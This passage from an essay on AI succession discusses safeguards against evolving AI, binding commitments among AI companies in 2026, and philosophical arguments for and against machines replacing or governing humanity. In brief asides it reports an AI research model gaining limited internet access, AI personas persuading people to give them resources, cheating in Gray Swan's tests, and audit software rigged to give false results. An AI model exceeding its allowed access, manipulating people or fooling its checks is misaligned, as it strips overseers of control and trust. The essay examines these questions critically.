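| Inheritance | Review of adapters and merges (Müller and colleagues); lineage records and revocable variants (Rana and Singh) | Anyone can alter published weights without keeping records |
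| Variation | Designed motives and limits on action (Hendrycks); caps on computing power (Aguirre) | Designers may miss flaws, and changing a prompt needs almost no computing power |
| Criteria of success | Tests that make deception costly (Müller and colleagues); strict liability (Aguirre); objective tests (Harris) | They work only on harms that testers or courts can detect |

Controls on copying and inheritance are most useful against feral AI, but they would also help with systems that change while in use. Rana and Singh cite an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, so a check before release would examine a version that was soon replaced.

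The three groups of safeguards against evolving AI would do little about displacement by competition, because firms want copies of the AI that displaces people, and even a perfectly obedient system can replace a whole department. To change that, governments would have to alter what firms gain from replacing people, for example by taxing the use of AI as well as wages. None of the safeguards does this directly.

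Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research recommend complete central control over copying. Enforcing it in every country, and on every private computer that holds a model's weights, would also require something close to a singleton, a single world authority.

### Binding promises in 2026

Assadi points out that rivals may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all, because none can be sure the others will keep it. Courts can enforce a contract within a country, but nobody can reliably enforce one between states. Several events in 2026 tested how far AI companies could get toward such an agreement.

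On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January.

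The accord shows that rivals will accept the same duties at the same time if a government brings them together. But it is not yet evidence that they will keep a promise that makes them lose the lead, because hiring an auditor is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Also, none of the six is a Chinese developer.

Audits have to be hard to fool, too. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament, in which entrants wrote inspection software that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a state could take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Software for checking AI systems could contain similar tricks.

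State laws are more binding. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

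These laws partly solve the commitment problem, because a developer that publishes its safety plans knows that its large competitors must do the same. But the laws mainly require disclosure and audits, so a company can obey them and still race. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The fine alone wouldn't deter a company that stood to gain more than that by hiding an incident, though the threat of lawsuits or lost customers might.

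Without waiting for its rivals, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). So a leading developer can stop quickly when something goes wrong, despite competition. But both pauses were short, and neither obliged anyone else to stop. A company that paused for two years while its rivals continued would take a far greater risk.

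Agreeing on a longer pause could be legally risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

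The lawsuit does not prove that the companies agreed on anything. But competition law forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they sell, because this usually harms customers, and a joint slowdown can look much the same from outside. Companies that want to hold each other to a slowdown therefore have good reason to ask for legislation instead of making a private deal.

National legislation doesn't bind other countries, however. Assadi discusses a proposal for treaties in which each country deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if it breaks the agreement. In the example of the two laboratories, a deposit of more than 4 would be enough if inspectors caught half of all violations. A government that expected AI to decide its next war might still break the agreement and accept the loss.

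## Would replacement by machines be good?

Some people would let machines succeed humanity even if a treaty could prevent it, because they think the machines would make better use of the future. No forecast can settle that judgement about value. Surviving competition proves only that something is good at surviving. Barnyard grass survived centuries of weeding, and agents that miscalculated took over the token market, but neither success was good for anyone else.

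Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, blurs this difference. Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes the movement's principles in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. They begin with the physical claim that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns more of it into entropy (roughly, disorder), then make it a goal to speed this up. Even if the physics is right, the goal doesn't follow from it, just as a forest fire's ability to turn stored energy into disorder quickly isn't a reason to start one.

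### The case for succession

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life, according to a Business Insider report that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Speciesism means giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species. If a machine could feel pain as intensely as a person does, it would be hard to explain why its pain should matter less because it came from silicon. People have used race and sex as excuses for ignoring suffering, and most of us now condemn this. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Richard Sutton made a similar point when a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He said he did not think there was "anything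 sacred about human DNA".

If machines' interests count, so do the number and quality of their lives. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres (2025) quotes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that artificial creatures may one day make better use of limited resources than humans do. Suppose the resources that support one person with a welfare of 50 could instead support ten machines with a welfare of 80 each. Total welfare would rise from 50 to 800. Shiller concludes that people should then choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones, and so bring about human extinction. This is the strongest version of the case because, in principle, the last humans could live out their lives while machines took the place of the children they would have had.

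Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a machine he calls a "worthy successor", so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it run the government and determine the future of life. He wants it to exceed all of humanity combined in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks that if machines could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, people should let them.

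Only the last of Faggella's four criteria is about whether succession would be good. Competition may well produce machines that are capable, intelligent and hard to destroy, but those machines could have no moral value.

### How many people want this?

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors in a $30 million San Francisco mansion. According to Futurism's summary of Wired's report, he said the guests included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion, and researchers from all the top Western laboratories. He told Wired that the big laboratories know AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it.

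A second symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did staff from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through.

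Guest lists are weak evidence of support, however. One speaker in New York, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. According to The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Faggella interviewed for his series on worthy successors, also thinks of AI as a set of tools, which might help people become wiser. Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view, and Torres places it close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, but neither cites a survey. The two events show that some staff of leading laboratories hold the view and that others are willing to attend an event to discuss it.

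Torres also counts Eliezer Yudkowsky as a supporter. Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. But he is also one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, because he thinks nobody knows how to make it turn out that way. Classing him with Faggella hides the disagreement that matters most in practice. Kulveit points out that it is much easier to defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable than the claim that whatever arrives by default will be good.

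Torres's argument about the word "extinction" is stronger. Torres calls it terminal extinction if our species dies out, and final extinction if it also leaves no successors. If we died out after building machines to replace us, our extinction would be terminal but not final. Some writers count such successors as part of "humanity", so they can promise to prevent human extinction while accepting the death of every human being.

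### Handing moral decisions to AI

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, as long as they reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. This form of succession need not replace anyone, since people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

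He gives three reasons. Developers can aim for virtue when they build a mind, which evolution never did. A superintelligence would be better than people at answering hard factual questions, such as how to prevent a small group from destroying a civilisation. And it could make decisions fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

Adelstein thinks the stakes are enormous because plausible moral theories disagree about what a good future would contain. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold, which is 10 in this example:

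| | 1 million people, welfare 100 each | 1 billion people, welfare 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Value under totalism | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Value with a critical level of 10 | 90 million | −9 billion |

A totalist would prefer the larger population, which would be a disaster under the other theory. Adelstein expects people to get such questions wrong or ignore the answers. He guesses that a future aimed at no particular values would be worth less than a tenth of one aimed at a compromise between reasonable theories, and that this second future would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one. If there are no moral facts, he wants AI systems to act like a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection.

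The same example can also be used against him. An AI system that controlled whole galaxies could fill them with barely happy lives because of one philosophical error. Human disagreement wastes many opportunities, but it also makes it hard for anyone to commit a mistake of that size.

Adelstein therefore sets conditions for the handoff. People should first have strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming, have stable preferences but remain open to argument, and are far more intelligent than people. The systems should also have made good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company, and be better at philosophy than the best humans.

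The last condition is the hardest to check. Professional philosophers could judge an AI system's arguments, but on Forethought's podcast Adelstein and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could recognise philosophy far better than their own. Testers may select for conventional opinions if they reject conclusions that seem weird, or for rhetoric if they reward convincing arguments. Kulveit notes that some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Adelstein finds today's AI systems nicer and more reflective than people, but the cheating in Gray Swan's tests suggests that good manners in conversation are weak evidence of virtue.

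### Would a handoff take away people's votes?

Adelstein replies that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though he warns against taking the number literally. If those minds have interests, a government that ignored those interests would commit an injustice on a vast scale. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote us.

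This is a serious argument for protecting digital minds, but a weaker one for giving each of them a vote. If each copy of a model had a vote, a company running 101 million copies would control every election in a country with 100 million human voters. Before giving software the vote, a democracy would have to decide whether identical copies count as one citizen or as millions.

Adelstein also compares the handoff to electing representatives. But voters can dismiss a representative, and it is unclear whether they could dismiss a superintelligence. He and Moorhouse discussed whether people should keep the power to reverse a handoff or deliberately give it up. Adelstein's condition that the AI systems stay open to argument would not replace that power, because the systems themselves would judge which arguments were good.

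Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. People hand over trust when they give AI systems the power to ruin them and rely on the systems not to use it. They hand over decisions when AI systems in effect choose what happens, even if a person still formally approves the choices. A government that let AI systems run its power stations while ministers set energy policy would have handed over trust but few decisions. A mayor who approved whatever an AI system proposed, but could switch it off and bring back the old staff, would have handed over decisions but little trust.

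An AI system could deserve trust and still make decisions that people would regret. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity that hires a scrupulously honest chief executive whose values differ from the board's. He expects those in charge of AI programmes to trust the systems too early, while the danger is still high, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. He also suggests that two rival states that do not believe each other's promises might let AI systems they both trust enforce a treaty, which could solve the commitment problem that makes a pause so difficult. But they would need better evidence about the systems than they have about each other.

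### Successors as insurance

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) proposes building successors only as a fallback. It treats human extinction as a great loss. Following the philosopher Guy Kahane, it argues that if Earth has the only valuable life in the universe, the end of that life might be the end of all value. The paper imagines a slow threat, such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable viruses, that would give people time to build humanoid robots. These robots would learn to imitate the best human characteristics, and an algorithm would help choose which characteristics to pass on.

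Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that planning for AI successors accepts extinction too quickly, when the same effort could go into preventing it. He also considers the reply that prevention may fail, and that having no plan for this would be irresponsible. Which side is right depends on how much the successors' future would be worth. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction, and a given sum could either reduce that to 9% or create a 50% chance that successors would survive our extinction. Spending it on prevention would save 1% of the expected value of the human future. Spending it on successors would save 10% × 50% = 5% of the value of theirs. Successors would therefore be the better use of the money only if their future were worth more than a fifth of ours.

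Erler doubts that it would be worth nearly that much if the robots were not conscious, which Lavazza and Vilaça allow for. He asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly or finished a great novel, if nobody would ever consciously hear the music or read the book. He thinks the proposal would be much stronger if it aimed at conscious successors.

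The insurance also fails if AI itself causes the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop a rogue superintelligence, but Erler replies that a network able to do that could presumably save humanity too. They also suggest that the superintelligence might be an acceptable successor, since humans made and educated it. Erler considers this unlikely, because the standard fear is of an unconscious system that relentlessly pursues a badly chosen goal.

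### Conscious individuals or empty machinery?

Alexander would accept a future without humans in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we could not understand and remember us fondly. He contrasts this with a catastrophe in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving nothing conscious. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

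His first test is whether the machines would be conscious. Consciousness might come with any information processing clever enough to outcompete us, or it might belong to a small class of systems that includes brains and excludes computers. A language model that learned from human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any. This weakens the best reply to the uncertainty, which is that people can't prove other people are conscious either, and that an advanced AI system might give similar evidence through its behaviour. Selection also distorts what models say about themselves. Kulveit observes that AI personas attract money and protection by claiming to be conscious, while companies often instruct their models to deny it. Both the claims and the denials are therefore weak evidence.

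His second test is individuality. Alexander would be more willing to accept successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he isn't sure that a million copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Much of what people value, including friendship and generosity, requires other individuals, so a single vast mind would lack it even if, as a successionist could argue, it had wonderful experiences.

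Alexander also worries about art and curiosity. Any capable system would study physics, because it is useful for almost everything. But music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, so strong selection for some other goal could remove it. A successionist might reply that machines would invent their own pleasures, but this is a hope, since nobody has built such machines yet.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with machines, so that human consciousness survives. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. A merged mind might be competitive only for a similarly short period, which would probably be over before surgeons could create one.

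### Loyalty, rights and consent

Even if the machines passed all his tests, Alexander would still resist some kinds of succession. He imagines a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes of their own, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want to stop them if people found a way. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, whatever the merits of those who would replace them.

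Opposing replacement need not be speciesist. Page may be right that a conscious machine's interests would count as much as ours, but equal consideration doesn't oblige anyone to die for somebody else's benefit. A hospital may not kill a patient to make room for a happier one, and that rule doesn't depend on species, since both patients are human.

Alexander's answer does not apply to Shiller's proposal, which doesn't require killing anyone. Opponents of that proposal have to rely on loyalty to their own kind, as Nina Panickssery does. The best reply is that loyalty has limits. For example, a father may spend his savings on his daughter's education but may not rob another child to pay for it. Similarly, loyalty to humanity would not excuse cruelty to conscious machines. But it does seem enough to justify having children, since couples don't normally have to show that their baby will be happier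 than anyone else who might have used the same food and housing.

Consent is another problem. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Successionists can reply that no generation asks everyone's permission before changing the world, and that nobody held a global vote on farming or the internet. But people who disliked the internet could still campaign for laws to control it, which would be impossible for people who had lost all their power.

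Sutton has said people should not resist succession, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. He told Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that biological extinction was irrelevant because human understanding and consciousness could continue without us. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that Page and Sutton wanted to gamble with humanity's future, and that doing so should be a crime.

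Adelstein's plan to divide up space comes closest to respecting people who refuse, since they would keep control of everything near home. It would still depend on trust, because people in the solar system could not enforce the agreement against machines that controlled the rest of the galaxy.

### A choice that nobody could undo

People who wait can still hand over power to machines later, but if they hand it over now, they may be unable to take it back. Suppose a human future is worth 1 and a machine future would be worth either 10 or nothing, depending on whether the machines are good. The expected value of handing over now is 10 times the probability that they are good. If people wait and find out which kind of machine they have, they can hand over power to good machines and otherwise keep the human future.

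| Chance that the machines are good | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if its risk of losing everything is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 1% |

Someone who gives succession an even chance of being ten times better than a human future should therefore still wait, unless waiting carries at least a 9% risk of losing everything. Those who are nearly certain have much less reason to wait. The calculation assumes that waiting would reveal the answer, but research on consciousness might make no progress. Kulveit also argues for waiting because both individuals and humanity as a whole could become much wiser first. A wiser humanity might still choose to hand over to machines, but it would better understand what it was giving up.

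Adelstein's best reply is that waiting has its own risks. Over long periods, human values will drift anyway towards whatever spreads most easily, unless somebody locks them in. He finds lock-in frightening too, since few of us would want to live under the values of ancient Egypt for ever. While we wait, people might also spread factory farming to other planets or create digital minds and mistreat them.

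These are real dangers, but some could be prevented without a handoff. Governments could ban factory farming in space, or forbid companies to build minds that might suffer, while people remained in charge. Drift is also less worrying while each generation can correct the last one's mistakes, as people did when they abolished slavery. A handoff could make such corrections impossible, even if the AI systems were sincerely trying to do good.

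### Does the idea spread because it is comforting?

Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for successionism. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, which conflicts with their desire to think of themselves as good. An ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as noble or inevitable relieves this discomfort and lets them see themselves as heroes. It can also console people who are sad that machines may soon outdo them at everything they are proud of.

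Kulveit's explanation is plausible and testable. He expects the tension to be greater the closer people are to AGI development, so successionism should be more common among those who train the most capable models than among, say, engineers who maintain payroll software. A survey that found no difference would be evidence against his explanation. But a difference could also arise because people who already liked the idea of succession were more eager to take jobs at AI laboratories.

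One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit had said he was setting aside whether the ideas were true, and put his counter-arguments in an appendix. The commenter added that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety, since people who warn of disaster also get to be heroes and some earn a living from it. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about doom.

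Explaining successionism as a comforting belief doesn't refute it, because comforting beliefs can be true. But if researchers would be drawn to the idea whether or not it was correct, its acceptance by many of them is weak evidence for it. The same caution applies to the opinions of safety researchers. Both groups' arguments still need to be answered on their merits.

### Where the two sides really differ

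Much of the dispute would disappear if everyone knew what the machines would be like. Faggella, Yudkowsky and Alexander could all accept some future in which conscious machines flourished without us, but Yudkowsky and Alexander do not expect today's methods to produce such a future by default. Better evidence about consciousness and about how AI systems behave when they have power could bring the three writers closer to agreement.

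Other disagreements would remain even then. Suppose kind, conscious and clearly distinct machines asked people to have no more children, and promised to look after everyone already alive. Shiller's argument implies that people should agree if the machines would have better lives. Panickssery would refuse, because she wants her own family and their descendants to continue. No experiment could prove either of them wrong, because they disagree about whether better lives for others are a reason to give up having descendants.

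They might also disagree about who should answer the machines. Someone who thinks only the quality of the outcome matters could let a wise minority accept for everyone, but someone who thinks people have a right to a say in their own future would regard that as a takeover, however good the machines turned out to be.
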